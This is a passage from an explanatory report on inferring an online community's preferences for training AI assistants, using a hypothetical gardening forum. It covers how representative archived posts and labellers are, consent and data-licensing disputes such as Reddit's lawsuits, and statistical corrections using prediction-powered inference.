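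Votes did not filter this text out. La Cava and colleagues compared the scores of AI-written and human comments in the same subreddit and month. They found no consistent difference in 76 of 102 comparisons, and the AI comments scored higher in 25 of the other 26. But the AI comments were also longer on average, and the comparison did not adjust for length or topic. Some of the higher-scoring flagged comments in r/teenagers predate ChatGPT. La Cava and colleagues think early text generators wrote the flagged comments from that time, but the detector may have mistaken repetitive human writing for AI text.

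Newer figures come from Pangram, which makes an AI detector. Its browser extension scanned about a million items that consenting users saw on five platforms between April and June 2026. PPC Land (2026) reports that Pangram classed 4.4% of the Reddit items as AI-written. The rate was 11.6% for posts that start a thread, and Pangram classed 98.1% of replies as human-written. The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop* reports that Pangram classed 3% of Reddit items with 50 to 250 words as fully AI-written, compared with 13% of longer ones.

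Pangram's chief executive told 404 Media that the true rates are probably higher, because people who install an AI detector are more likely to block accounts that post AI text (*LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*). The difference between posts and replies favours methods that learn from replies, such as DGRO, over PUGC, which uses posts as references for grading answers.

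Ibrahim and Zaki measured only whether AI text grew faster in some kinds of subreddit than in others. Between 2021–22 and 2024–25, the share of AI-written posts rose 2–3 percentage points more in the practical subreddits than in the hobby ones, but they found no such difference for comments. However, detectors are much less reliable on comments. The better of their two detectors had an AUC of 0.94 at telling GPT-4o's comments from human ones, but only 0.70 for a 2026 model, GLM-5.2. The hobby group, which included r/houseplants, served as the baseline, so we can't tell from the study how much AI text a gardening forum contains.

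Averages across a whole platform don't show whose preferences its writing reflects. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (Liu, 2026) tracked how often 3.8 million answers on 170 sites used 56 words that language models overuse. Use of these words rose about 14% above its earlier trend. On the third of sites where authors and others edited answers least, it rose about 29% relative to similar words, and on the most edited third it did not change. These changes in vocabulary don't measure the share of answers written by AI, since people can pick up the same words.

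If just one of a small forum's ten regulars had a chatbot write all 50 of their comments, AI would account for 5% of the forum's comments. DGRO could give those comments disproportionate influence, because it favours replies that resemble many others, and La Cava and colleagues found that AI comments were more repetitive than human ones. Counting each author once would reduce that member's share to 1%.

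A developer could instead use only comments from before ChatGPT's release. This would remove nearly all the chatbot text, but also everything that newer members have written.

### Who is missing from labelled data

A labelling project can lose people who never receive an invitation, ignore it, or start but don't finish. Kumar and colleagues could not recruit enough members of the subreddits they studied. Only about a third of PRISM's participants returned for PRISM-X, and they may have liked chatbots more than those who didn't.

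Suppose the gardening forum asks all 1,000 members its question about feed, and 90% of the regulars, 60% of the occasional writers and 10% of the silent members reply. That gives 9, 54 and 90 answers, or 153 in total. If those who reply are typical of their group, 40% of the answers will support the view. This is closer to the true figure than either count from the archive, but still 8 points too high because active members were more likely to reply.

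Members who do reply may not give their real preference. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* warns that people who wrongly believe their peers support a norm may also pretend to support it when a researcher asks. A robot that learned from their answers would follow a norm that many of them want to abandon. Labelling reveals real preferences better than public posts in this case only if members trust that nobody else on the forum will see their answers.

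### Weighting, quotas and recruitment

The easiest correction is to count each author once, by giving every comment a weight of $1/n_i$, where $n_i$ is the number of comments its author wrote. This assumes that each account belongs to a different person and that authors can reasonably represent everyone in the community. It also requires a record of which account wrote each comment. Ibrahim and Zaki chose not to collect account histories because their sample included forums for grieving people and survivors of abuse, where tracking an account could reveal who someone is.

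A developer who knows the size of each group in the community can correct for different response rates. The estimate is

$$\hat\mu = \sum_g \frac{N_g}{N}\,\bar y_g$$

where $N_g$ is the number of members in group $g$, $N$ is the total and $\bar y_g$ is the average answer from that group. In the example, the regulars' answers get a total weight of 1%, the occasional writers' 9% and the silent members' 90%. The estimate falls from 40% to the correct 32%, with a margin of about 8.5 points.

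Weighting works only if the people who answer resemble the others in their group. Suppose the 90 silent members who replied were unusually keen gardeners and 45% of them held the view, compared with 30% of silent members overall. The weighted estimate would be 46%, worse than the unweighted figure in the earlier case, and researchers could not detect the error from the 153 answers.

The same formula doesn't help with an archive because it needs data from every group. Silent members make up 90% of the forum but wrote nothing, so there is no $\bar y_g$ for them. Weighting authors by age or education instead would assume that silent members think like authors of the same age or education. Most forums also don't have their authors' ages.

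| Method | Estimated support | What would make the estimate reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Count comments | 66% | People who write more think like everyone else |
| Count each author once | 53% | Silent members think like authors |
| Count the 153 answers equally | 40% | People who reply think like those who don't |
| Weight the 153 answers by activity | 32% | People who reply think like others in their activity group |
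| Random sample of 200 | 32% | Everyone in the sample answers |

Quotas apply a similar correction during recruitment. The developer decides in advance how many people to include from each group and stops recruiting from a group once it is full. Zhang and colleagues balanced the labellers in their national samples by age, gender and ethnicity. For a sample of 200 from the gardening forum, the developer could set quotas of 2 regulars, 18 occasional writers and 180 silent members.

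Quotas have the same weakness as weighting, because a sample can match the community on every trait in the quotas but differ on something else that matters, such as whether members garden organically. A filled quota also doesn't show how many people refused. The quota of 180 silent members is filled whether the first 180 people asked all agreed or 700 others refused first. A project that uses quotas should therefore report how many people it asked.

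To reduce these problems, the forum has to persuade more silent members to answer. It could pick 200 members at random, write to each one, send reminders and keep the task to a few minutes. This is usually a better use of effort than an open invitation, because the forum can spend more time on each person who hasn't replied.

Some silent members may have no view about feed because they grow only roses. Forcing them to choose would add random answers and pull the result towards 50%, so the task should include a "no preference" option. The forum would then have to decide whether its 32% is a share of all members or of members with an opinion.

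### Groups that labelling does not reach

A random sample requires a list of members, a way to contact them and their willingness to answer. Many communities have none of these. Gerard and Volkova argue that methods based on explicit labels exclude most online communities, especially those that have no institution behind them or that discuss sensitive subjects. People in an eating-disorder forum may write openly under a pseudonym but refuse to join a company's labelling project.

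Hiring outsiders to label on a community's behalf could be worse than using an archive of the community's own writing. Gerard and Volkova warn that outsiders may misrepresent a community or judge it by the standards of another culture. If members don't do the labelling themselves, a biased archive may be the only evidence that comes from them.

Text can also capture the preferences of people who don't meet a labelling project's entry requirements. Community Alignment's labellers had to know some English and use unfamiliar software, whereas people post on VKontakte in Russian with tools they already know. An archive can preserve the views of members who have died or left, if the community still wants those views to count.

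Like the gardening archive, however, an archive from an eating-disorder forum overrepresents its most active members, and here the members who don't post are hard to survey. Models also tend to predict the preferences of small communities least accurately.

The way a developer summarises the text can exclude more people. Lin and Wei built each subreddit's profile from its 50 most upvoted posts and described discussions using the top 20 comments in a thread. If 30% of the gardeners disagreed with the majority about feed, their posts might never reach the top 50. The profile would then show no disagreement, even though the archive contained plenty. Drawing posts at random from different authors would give that minority a better chance of appearing.

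### Who belongs to a community and who speaks for it

The 32% figure is correct only if "the community" means all 1,000 registered members. If it means only the people who contribute, the correct figure is 53%. The 66% from counting comments also fairly describes what a newcomer would read on the forum.

Active members arguably deserve more influence. They know the subject, they answer the questions, and an assistant that gives advice they think is wrong would create work for them. But silent members may have joined to read advice, and they outnumber the regulars 90 to one. Whose preferences should count most depends partly on what the assistant is for. The regulars' preferences matter most if it drafts replies for them to check, but silent members have at least as good a claim if every member will use it privately.

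An assistant may also answer newcomers, who aren't members yet, so their preferences appear in neither the archive nor a survey of members. A newcomer might want a quick recommendation for plant food, while members want newcomers to check the roots first. The forum can reasonably put its own standards first, but it would be wrong to describe the result as what users prefer.

Researchers often draw a community's boundary themselves. Lin and Wei treated each subreddit as a community, whereas Chu and colleagues used clusters of Twitter users who retweeted each other. A subreddit has rules, and moderators whom a developer can ask, but a retweet cluster has neither. Its members may not know that anyone regards them as a group, and none of them has the authority to accept or correct a description of the group's preferences.

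Moderators are the obvious people to approach in a forum because they know which rules cause arguments and can provide what nobody else can, such as removed posts and a way to contact silent members. But their authority to enforce the rules doesn't make them representative of the members. They have already shaped the archive by deciding which comments survive. If they also choose the labellers and settle disagreements, their preferences affect the data again at each of those steps.

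Moderators can also close off access to a community. They blocked He and colleagues' surveys, and in the summer of 2023 many subreddits restricted posting to protest Reddit's new charges for data access. Ibrahim and Zaki excluded those months from their comparisons. A developer who included them would have less text from the subreddits that took part, whether or not their ordinary members supported the protest.

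The gardening forum's moderators could help write the questions and send the invitations, while a random sample of members supplied the labels. The forum could then publish how many people in each activity group answered and let members challenge the results before anyone trains the assistant.

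## What members have consented to

A forum's members can object to a training project only if they know about it. People who label answers know they are taking part, but people whose old posts become training data usually don't.

### What posters and labellers agree to

Suppose one gardener posted advice about yellow leaves on a forum in 2019, and another agrees in 2026 to compare answers to help train the forum's assistant. Both contributions may influence the assistant, but only the second gardener made theirs for that purpose.

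| | Forum poster | Paid labeller |
|---|---|---|
| What they know | Other people can read the post | Their judgments will serve as data for a stated purpose |
| What they agree to | The site's general terms | A particular task |
| What they receive | Use of the forum | Pay |
| What they can withdraw before training | The post, though copies may survive | Their further work and, if the project allows it, their labels |
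| What they can withdraw after training | Usually nothing | Usually nothing, unless the developer retrains the model |

Reddit's general terms give it broad rights over what users post. Redact, a company that sells a tool for deleting posts, quotes the version in force since July 2026 in *Reddit sells your posts to train AI*. Users grant Reddit a royalty-free, "perpetual, irrevocable" licence, which Reddit can pass on to other companies. The terms now give AI training as an example of what the licence covers.

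That example seems to be recent. In its *AB 587 Terms of Service Report (H1 2024)*, a filing required by California law, Reddit reported that it had just added an example from its Public Content Policy to the licence. The posts that He and colleagues used date from 2019 to 2022, and those in VASTU from 2016 and 2017. The people who wrote them had accepted a licence, but probably not one that mentioned AI, and they had granted it to Reddit, not to researchers.

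Labellers' consent has weaknesses too. Many people find consent forms as hard to understand as a website's terms, and a purpose such as "improving AI models" covers many uses. Anyone can download an open dataset such as Community Alignment, so its labellers could not have known every way their choices would be used. But they could at least refuse before they produced any data.

### The argument for using public posts

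The usual defence of using posts without asking is that the posts are already public and researchers study them in bulk, so the risk to any one person is low. Gerard and Volkova make roughly this defence of DGRO, their method of learning from where accepted replies cluster. They used publicly available data, had no contact with members, did not try to identify anyone and analysed communities as a whole. Research rules in the United States often support this defence, since studying public information usually doesn't count as research on human subjects.

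There is a reasonable intuition that a model may learn from a community's writing without asking its members. A newcomer who reads a gardening forum for a year and picks up its manners needs nobody's permission. Contacting everyone who wrote one of several million comments would also be impractical.

But people can know that a post is public without expecting researchers to collect it. In July 2016, 268 people with public Twitter accounts answered a survey about academic research that uses tweets. About 61% had not known that such research took place, and 65% thought researchers should not be able to use tweets without permission. The table shows how they felt about different uses of their own tweets, leaving out those who were neutral.

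| Use | Uncomfortable | Comfortable |
|---|---|---|
| Only a computer program reads the tweet | 17% | 53% |
| Researchers analyse it with millions of others | 21% | 53% |
| A paper quotes it without the username | 26% | 48% |
| Researchers read it themselves | 37% | 38% |
| Researchers analyse it with a few dozen others | 47% | 29% |
| Researchers use the person's entire Twitter history | 49% | 33% |
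| Researchers use it after the person has deleted it | 64% | 16% |
| Nobody tells the person about the research | 67% | 17% |

These answers support part of the defence. Most respondents were comfortable with automatic analysis of millions of tweets, which is close to what DGRO does. But two-thirds were uncomfortable if nobody told the writers, and usually nobody does when preferences are inferred from their writing.

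Many of the Twitter users surveyed seem to have objected more to not being asked than to the research itself. When asked whether they would let a university researcher use one of their tweets, 53% said yes, 14% said no, and 33% said it would depend on the circumstances. This suggests that a developer who asked would often get permission, but the developer can't treat the survey itself as permission.

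The survey is only an indirect guide to views on AI training. Respondents were mostly Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, and they answered questions about universities several years before ChatGPT. A company training a commercial product might get a less favorable response. BetaNews' *Google can now train AI with Reddit posts* reported that users were angry about Google's deal for access to Reddit's posts, though such complaints don't show how many users felt that way.

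*Privacy in Public* (2023) explains why a post's visibility is a poor guide to what its writer expects. People choose how to present themselves to the readers they have in mind, but the internet is permanent and searchable, so others can later reinterpret their words in a new setting. A gardener who joked "never trust anyone selling feed" to a few regulars did not mean it as advice for an official assistant to give. People may also not realise how much counts as public. Under Reddit's *Privacy Policy*, public content includes usernames, some profile information and related metadata as well as posts.

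### How much protection large numbers give

A dataset can be large overall and still contain little from some groups. ComPRed has 1.37 million training pairs, but only 53 come from r/transsupport. Each pair contains two comments, so that community contributed at most 106 comments, which is closer to the survey's "few dozen" than to its "millions".

Kumar and colleagues removed the usernames from ComPRed but kept the subreddit names because their method depends on them. They acknowledge that a model which links preferences to a subreddit could let others infer the beliefs, interests and behaviour of that subreddit's users. This can affect people who are not in the dataset. For example, an insurer could use a model of an eating-disorder forum to guess how its members behave, and base its treatment of any known member on that guess.

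He and colleagues similarly admit that users might not know their posts had helped to produce Community-Cross-Instruct's models, which mimic them, or why anyone was surveying those models. They also write that automatic surveys could reveal things about people or groups who never agreed to it. Their safeguards include removing identifying information, reporting results for whole communities and following ethics rules. They promise to obtain explicit consent "where possible", but the paper doesn't describe any posters giving it.

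Quoting posts creates a more direct risk. One journalist searched for a tweet quoted in a research paper and contacted its writer, who had not known about the research. Gerard and Volkova's paper prints real members' replies next to the models' answers, including replies from eating-disorder communities. Unless they changed the wording, someone might find the original posts with a search engine. Training on a reply about tomatoes poses little risk, but developers might also apply these methods to communities where the risk is greater.

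### Whether inference spares sensitive groups

Gerard and Volkova defend the use of public posts and also argue that, for eating-disorder communities, learning from existing behaviour avoids the ethical problems of labelling, including "consent issues and potential re-traumatization".

Labelling could plausibly distress members. Someone in recovery might have to compare dozens of model-written replies about bingeing or fasting, some of which could be harmful. Inferring preferences from existing posts requires nothing from members. Some people still have to read distressing material, since Gerard and Volkova needed experts to judge examples from each community, but they read less of it and have training. Gerard and Volkova provide no data on how members would feel about labelling, or about discovering later that a model had learned from their posts.

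The point about consent is much weaker. Labelling raises consent issues because researchers have to ask people who may be unwell or may feel pressure to agree. Inference avoids these issues because researchers don't ask anyone. Elsewhere in the same paper, Gerard and Volkova write that a community's acceptance of behaviour should not be treated as endorsement or consent. They are discussing norms, but the reasoning applies at least as strongly to training. If upvoting a reply doesn't mean endorsing the norm behind it, it can hardly mean agreeing to let a model learn from the vote.

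Whether an ethics board's approval can substitute for members' consent depends on what consent is for. If it is meant to protect people from harm, approval is a reasonable substitute, and careful researchers could sometimes protect members better by not involving them. But researchers' care cannot replace consent if its purpose is to give people control over what others do with their words. Gerard and Volkova seem to accept both purposes. Their study had an ethics board's approval, but for deployment they want openness about the use of community data and, where feasible, a way for members to opt out.

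Asking permission is separate from labelling. A forum could post a short notice about a proposed use of its archive and let members refuse, without showing them any replies about fasting. This would prevent most of the distress that concerns Gerard and Volkova. Some members might find the notice itself upsetting, so people who know the community should help write it.

The moderators who removed He and colleagues' surveys showed that a community can have a clear way of turning researchers away while its archive remains open to them. They were not objecting to training, since many subreddits remove any survey.

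### Withdrawing after training

People also change their minds about what they post under pseudonyms. *Even pseudonyms and throwaways delete their Reddit posts* points out that Reddit hosts a lot of personal discussion, more than Wikipedia and much of Twitter, and that nearly all of it is open to any browser or search engine. Deleting a post from the site does not change a model already trained on it.

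Suppose the gardener deletes the 2019 advice. Under ComPRed's rules, the comment could appear in up to five pairs from its thread. Removing those pairs from the dataset would not change a model already trained on them. Kumar and colleagues warn that there may be no way to make a model unlearn preferences from comments that people later delete.

That is a serious problem for a very large model, but less so for a model adapted to a single community, because the developer can go back to the starting model and repeat the last stage of training without the withdrawn comments. In He and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a community's examples took about three minutes on four NVIDIA H100 chips, or 30 seconds on one chip with a method that adjusts fewer parameters. At those speeds, a forum could easily retrain its assistant every month.

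Retraining works only if the developer knows which examples came from which post. Removing usernames protects privacy, but it also makes comments harder to find when members want to withdraw them. A forum could solve this by keeping each comment's ID in a separate, protected file. Developers who use a model to convert comments into examples need more records, because GPT-4o wrote each of He and colleagues' examples after reading 50 comments from every subreddit. If a member withdrew one comment, the developer would have to regenerate all the examples from that batch.

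The starting model may have learned from the same post during its original training, and the forum can't change that. It also can't recall copies of a dataset that other people have downloaded. These limits apply to labels too. A labeller whose choices are attached to a pseudonym can ask the forum to leave them out of the next version, but copies people have already downloaded will still include them.

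### Access to Reddit's posts

A developer also needs lawful access to the text, which has become much harder to get for Reddit. Many researchers, including He and colleagues, used to rely on Pushshift, an independent archive of Reddit. Kumar and colleagues also used it, and they describe their source as the last licensed Reddit dataset open to the public.

According to *On TheoryOfReddit*, Pushshift kept posts that users had deleted from Reddit, required a separate request to remove the copies, and was slow to act on those requests. Some people used it specifically to find deleted messages. This was one of the stated reasons for ending its access to Reddit's data. The decision gave users more control over deleted posts, but it also made published results harder to check and gave Reddit more power to decide who can study its communities.

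Reddit now allows limited non-commercial access for free but requires approval for commercial use. In its complaint against the AI search company Perplexity, Reddit (2025) argues that the ban on unapproved commercial use applies no matter how a company obtained the posts. Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Unveils Public Content Policy as License Deals Expand* (2024) reports that licensed companies may not use posts or comments that people have deleted. Pixel Envy's *Reddit’s Partner Policies, Applicable to ‘A.I.’ Licensees, Prohibits Using Deleted Posts* questions whether such a rule can work once a model has learned from a post. A licensee could leave deleted posts out of every new dataset and still offer a model trained on them before they were deleted.

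### Reddit's lawsuits

Reddit is also asking courts to enforce its terms against companies without a licence. In June 2025 it sued Anthropic, which makes Claude, alleging that Anthropic's automated programs collected the comments of millions of users for training (O'Brien, 2025, *Reddit sues Anthropic for allegedly sneaking user comments to train Claude AI*).

Anthropic moved the case to federal court and argued that Reddit's claims were really copyright claims, which only federal law governs. In March 2026 a federal judge disagreed and sent the case back to state court in San Francisco. Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Gets Anthropic AI Scraping Suit Sent Back to State Court* (2026) quotes the judge's reasons, including alleged interference with "privacy covenants owed to users".

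In September 2026 a San Francisco judge largely rejected Anthropic's request to dismiss Reddit's lawsuit over AI content scraping (Berg, 2026, *Anthropic Can't Shake Reddit's AI Content-Scraping Suit*). Reddit can proceed with its claims for breach of contract, interference with contract and unfair competition, but it has to amend its claims for unjust enrichment and trespass on its computer systems if it wants to pursue them (National Law Review, 2026, *Terms of Service Just Got Teeth*). The ruling doesn't decide whether Anthropic did anything wrong, and the case is still pending.

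Reddit argues that without a licence and a connection to its system for managing deletions, nobody can confirm whether deleted posts are still part of Claude. The Decoder's *Reddit sues Anthropic for scraping site content to train Claude* reports that Reddit wants Anthropic to delete every model and dataset containing its content. The judge's reasoning also drew on Claude's answer that it did not know whether scraped Reddit data had been deleted. That answer is weak evidence about Anthropic's records, because a language model normally has no access to its developer's files.

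A New York case over similar conduct has gone somewhat differently, so American law on this question is far from settled. *Judge* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a federal judge allowed Reddit's claims that Perplexity and the data company SerpApi had evaded its technical protections. The judge dismissed Reddit's claims for unfair competition and unjust enrichment, ruling that federal copyright law overrides them. *Legit Purpose, Int'l Home Can't Stop Reddit Scraping Claims* (Koenig, 2026) reports that in December the court largely refused to release another company, Oxylabs, from the case.

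None of these rulings establishes that the people who wrote the posts agreed to anything. Reddit wants damages for lost licensing revenue, and a victory would strengthen its control over the posts. One data-scraping company has responded that the content belongs to users rather than to Reddit (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Data-Scraping Co. Says Reddit Must Face Counterclaims*). Even if the company is right, that doesn't mean it had the users' permission.

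### European rules and automatic opt-outs

European law gives posters rights regardless of what they have agreed with a platform. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a post that can be linked to a person is personal data even if everyone can read it. A developer needs a legal basis to train on it, but that basis need not be consent. Companies often rely on "legitimate interests", which requires them to show that they have a lawful purpose, that they need the data for it, and that people's rights don't outweigh it.

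In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepted that legitimate interests can justify training AI. It made people's reasonable expectations one of the factors to weigh. Evidence that most people don't know about a use of their data is therefore relevant to whether that use is lawful, as well as whether it is fair.

People also have a right to object. Meta offered its European users an objection form before it began training on adults' public posts in May 2025, and a court in Cologne refused to stop the training. An opt-out protects only people who notice it, and a member who left Facebook's gardening groups years ago might not. The rules are stricter for health information. One exception covers information that people have clearly made public themselves, but it is doubtful whether this applies to someone who wrote under a pseudonym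 in an eating-disorder forum.

Website owners can also state their preferences in a form that programs can read. Many use a file called robots.txt, which lists pages that automated visitors should avoid. In 2025 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, began work on a common vocabulary for preferences about AI use. Its drafts would let owners allow search engines but refuse AI training, either in robots.txt or in a message sent with each page.

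These signals are requests, and a program can ignore them. According to Mondaq's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC*, Reddit alleges that Anthropic disregarded robots.txt on Reddit while publicly claiming to respect it. The site's operator also chooses the signals on behalf of its members. A thread on the gardening forum might contain 40 comments by 25 members, but it has one web address, so a signal for that address applies to all of them. Members who disagree with the operator's decision to allow or refuse training can't make a different choice for their own comments.

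### When one person's permission is not enough

Asking each member separately would solve that problem, but most useful data involve several people, who would all have to agree. A preference pair from a forum usually has three writers: the person who asked the question and the two who replied. If each agrees with probability $c$, independently of the others, the share of pairs that have everyone's permission is $c^3$.

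| Share of writers who agree | Share of pairs with permission from all three |
|---|---|
| 90% | 73% |
| 70% | 34% |
| 53% | 15% |

The last row uses the share of Twitter users who would agree to a researcher's request. This calculation leaves out the people whose votes decided which reply was better. Direct labelling needs fewer permissions because a model can write the answers, and often only the labeller and the person who asked the question are involved.

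Individual permission also can't determine what happens to the group. DGRO estimates density from about 150 replies, so removing one reply changes the estimate by less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. A gardener who withdraws a comment keeps those words out of the training data, but the assistant will still sound like the forum. If a fertiliser company used the assistant to write convincing advertisements in the gardeners' voice, members who had refused permission would see them too.

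### Indigenous data and Te Hiku Media

Indigenous peoples have developed the clearest rules for this kind of shared interest, after long experience of outsiders collecting information about them and keeping the benefits. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network, published the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics). Under these principles, Indigenous peoples should benefit from data about them and have authority over its use. People who work with the data must show how it supports those peoples and consider their rights and wellbeing at every stage, including future uses.

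A developer needs more than individual consent to meet the principles of collective benefit and authority to control. Even if a thousand people each signed a form, the project could fail the first principle if a company sold the result back to them, and the second if the community had no say in later uses.

In 2018 Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, asked speakers of te reo Māori, the Māori language, to record themselves reading phrases aloud. About 2,500 people contributed roughly 310 hours of speech in ten days, and Te Hiku used the recordings to build speech recognition for the language. People took part because they knew and trusted the organisation, and because the project would help keep the language alive.

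Te Hiku describes itself as the guardian of the recordings and doesn't claim to own them. Its licence is named after *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori concept of guardianship. Others may use the data only in ways that benefit Māori. OpenAI trained its speech recognition model Whisper on audio from the internet, including well over a thousand hours that it classed as Māori. The speakers had no comparable chance to set conditions on its use.

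Te Hiku's recordings are examples of speech rather than preferences, but the project shows that asking a community directly can produce a lot of data quickly. It had advantages that most forums lack, including a trusted institution and a purpose its contributors cared about deeply. The gardening forum also doesn't have the authority of an Indigenous people, whose rights to govern themselves don't depend on a website. Its members can still borrow the practice of deciding together who may use the data and for what.

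### Group consent for direct labelling

Paying labellers and giving them clear forms doesn't remove the need for such a decision. Suppose 40 gardeners agree to compare answers, and the forum trains an assistant on their choices. They have consented to the use of their own labels, but they can't consent on behalf of the other 960 members to an assistant that speaks in the forum's name.

The labels also reveal something about people who took no part. If 36 of the 40 labellers dislike bottled feed, a company may reasonably guess that many other members do too. This hardly matters for fertiliser, but similar guesses about members of an eating-disorder forum could do real harm. A larger and more representative sample makes the guesses more accurate, so improving a labelling project can also make it reveal more about people who refused to take part.

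The Wikipedia editors who used Wikibench partly addressed this problem by requiring a strong consensus for wider use of their labels, rather than treating their own agreement as that of all editors.

The gardening forum could make the same distinction. It could ask all its members to approve a specific use, such as an assistant for newcomers that no company may resell, and set a date for reviewing the decision. Each member could then decide whether to label answers and whether to let the forum train on their old posts. A majority could approve the assistant without forcing anyone to contribute, and a member's agreement to contribute would not allow the forum to use the data for anything else.

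## Correcting inferred labels with a small number of direct ones

If the gardening forum's members approve both uses, the forum can combine many labels inferred from its archive with a few that members give directly. The direct labels are more useful for measuring how wrong the inferred ones are than for pooling with them, because adding 200 direct labels to 10,000 inferred ones would hardly change the average.

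### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general version of this idea for scientists who have many machine predictions but few careful measurements. To estimate an average, a developer takes three steps:

1. Average the inferred labels over a large set of $N$ items.
2. Have members label a small random sample of $n$ other items, and average the differences between their labels and the inferred ones.
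3. Add this average difference to the average from the first step.

If $f$ is an inferred label and $y$ a member's label, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(\tilde x_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i - f(x_i)\big)$$

where the $\tilde x_j$ are the items in the large set and the $x_i$ are the ones members checked. Survey statisticians already knew this formula as the difference estimator, and Angelopoulos and colleagues extended the approach to medians, regressions and other quantities. The estimate is right on average even if the inferred labels are badly biased. Its variance is

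$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\sigma^2_{y-f}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}$$

where $\sigma^2_{y-f}$ is the variance of the differences and $\sigma^2_f$ that of the inferred labels. With a large $N$, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the first term, so precision depends on how consistently the inferred labels match members' own.

Suppose a language model has written two answers to each of 10,000 gardening questions. Answer A asks about the plant, and answer B recommends a product. Labels inferred from the forum's archive favour A on 66% of the questions. The forum also draws 200 more questions of the same kind at random and asks a randomly chosen member to judge each one. On these 200 questions, the inferred labels favour A on 65% and the members favour it on 50%. The corrected figure for the 10,000 questions is 66 + (50 − 65) = 51%.

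Suppose also that the two kinds of label disagree on 50 of the 200 questions. The inferred label must then be A and the member's label B on 40 of them, and the reverse on 10. The variance of the differences is 0.25 − 0.15² = 0.2275, which gives a standard error of about 3.4 points. The 200 direct labels alone would give 50% with a standard error of 3.5 points. Using the 10,000 inferred labels therefore reduces the standard error only as much as having members judge about 16 more questions would.

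The correction still helps a forum that would otherwise have relied on its archive, because the uncorrected figure of 66% is about 15 points too high.

### How much work the text can save

The full correction can even do worse than the direct labels alone. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) explain in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* that, when only a small share of the data has direct labels, this happens if the variance of the inferred labels is more than twice their covariance with the direct ones. The gardening example narrowly avoids this, because the variance is 0.2275 and twice the covariance is 0.25.

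A refinement called PPI++ multiplies every inferred label by a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. At 0 the formula ignores the text, and at 1 it is the original correction. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), which applies the method to evaluation with automatic metrics, notes that any fixed weight keeps the estimate unbiased and that a well-chosen one never makes it less precise than the direct labels alone. The best weight for an average is

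$$\lambda = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(y,f)}{(1+n/N)\operatorname{Var}(f)}$$

In the example this is about 0.54. The estimate becomes 50.5% and the standard error falls to 3.0 points. Without the archive, members would have to judge about 74 more questions to get a standard error that low. Weighting therefore saves much more work than the original correction while using the same data.

The table shows how the saving depends on accuracy, which is how often an inferred label matches the member's own. Its figures are for a case with 200 direct labels, 10,000 inferred ones, an even split between A and B, and equally common errors in both directions.

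| Accuracy of inferred labels | Direct labels needed for the same precision without text: full correction | With the best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 141 | 219 |
| 75% | 196 | 265 |
| 85% | 323 | 385 |
| 90% | 476 | 537 |
| 95% | 909 | 971 |

Many methods that predict votes from text are right on roughly 64–72% of pairs, and they may match members' own choices less often. At 65% accuracy, when members have made 200 judgments, the best weight saves them only 19 judgments, and the full correction wastes 59 of the 200.

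Even with unlimited text, if the inferred labels were 65% accurate, combining them with the 200 direct labels would give a result only about as precise as one from 220 direct labels alone. The calculation that seven inferred labels can equal one direct label assumed random errors at a known rate, whereas prediction-powered inference must estimate the errors from the direct labels.

Disagreement among members also limits the number of labels saved. If members agree with each other as often as OpenAI's contractors did, even a method that always identified the majority's choice would match a single member only about 84% of the time. The 200 labels would then be equivalent to about 364 at most.

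With very few direct labels, the forum can't choose the weight reliably. Song and colleagues cite a result that, for normally distributed data, the weighted estimate beats the direct labels alone only if the correlation between the two kinds of label exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$. This threshold is 0.07 for 200 direct labels and 0.24 for 20. The correlation in the gardening example is 0.52, so text would probably help there even with a small sample.

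### Which items members should check

A developer may want members to check only the items with the least certain inferred labels, since those labels are the most likely to be wrong. This is a reasonable way to find errors, but it makes the simple correction invalid.

Suppose the method is uncertain about 2,000 of the 10,000 questions. Its labels overstate support for A by 40 points on those and by 8.75 points on the other 8,000, so the average error is still 15 points. If members check only the uncertain questions, the formula subtracts 40 from 66 and gives 26% support for A, when the correct figure is 51%.

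The forum can still check uncertain questions more often if every question has a known, non-zero chance of being checked. It then weights each difference by one divided by that chance. Here, that means weighting each group's average difference by the group's share of all questions, which gives the correct adjustment of 0.2 × (−40) + 0.8 × (−8.75) = −15.

Checking a larger share of the uncertain questions may improve precision only slightly. Suppose the inferred labels disagree with members on half of the uncertain questions and 18.75% of the others. Checking 50 uncertain questions and 150 others reduces the standard error from 3.4 points with a random sample to about 3.3. Checking 100 of each raises it to 3.6, because this leaves too few checks for the other questions, which make up 80% of the total. A random sample is therefore a sensible default unless nearly all the errors are in the uncertain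 group.

In Wikibench, editors chose what to label. Forum members should not do this, because the forum would not know each question's chance of selection. Song and colleagues warn that if the chance of a question being labelled depends on what its label would be, every method they consider gives biased results, including using the direct labels alone. This could happen if members who prefer product recommendations tend to skip the task. The formula also corrects the estimate towards the preferences of whoever does the labelling, so if only the ten regulars take part, the result describes their preferences.

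The 200 checked questions must also not be used to train the method that infers the labels. If a model had memorised members' answers to them, every difference would be zero and the estimate would stay at 66%. Song and colleagues call this double-dipping, and found that it made confidence intervals too narrow on a dataset of house prices. A forum with few direct labels can divide them into, say, five groups and predict the labels in each group with a model trained on the other four.

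### Correcting the training itself

Knowing that members prefer A 51% of the time doesn't tell a developer which of the 10,000 inferred labels are wrong. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) therefore applies the correction to the DPO loss instead of an average. It starts from a large set of pairs labelled by an AI evaluator and a smaller set labelled by people. In simplified form, the corrected loss is

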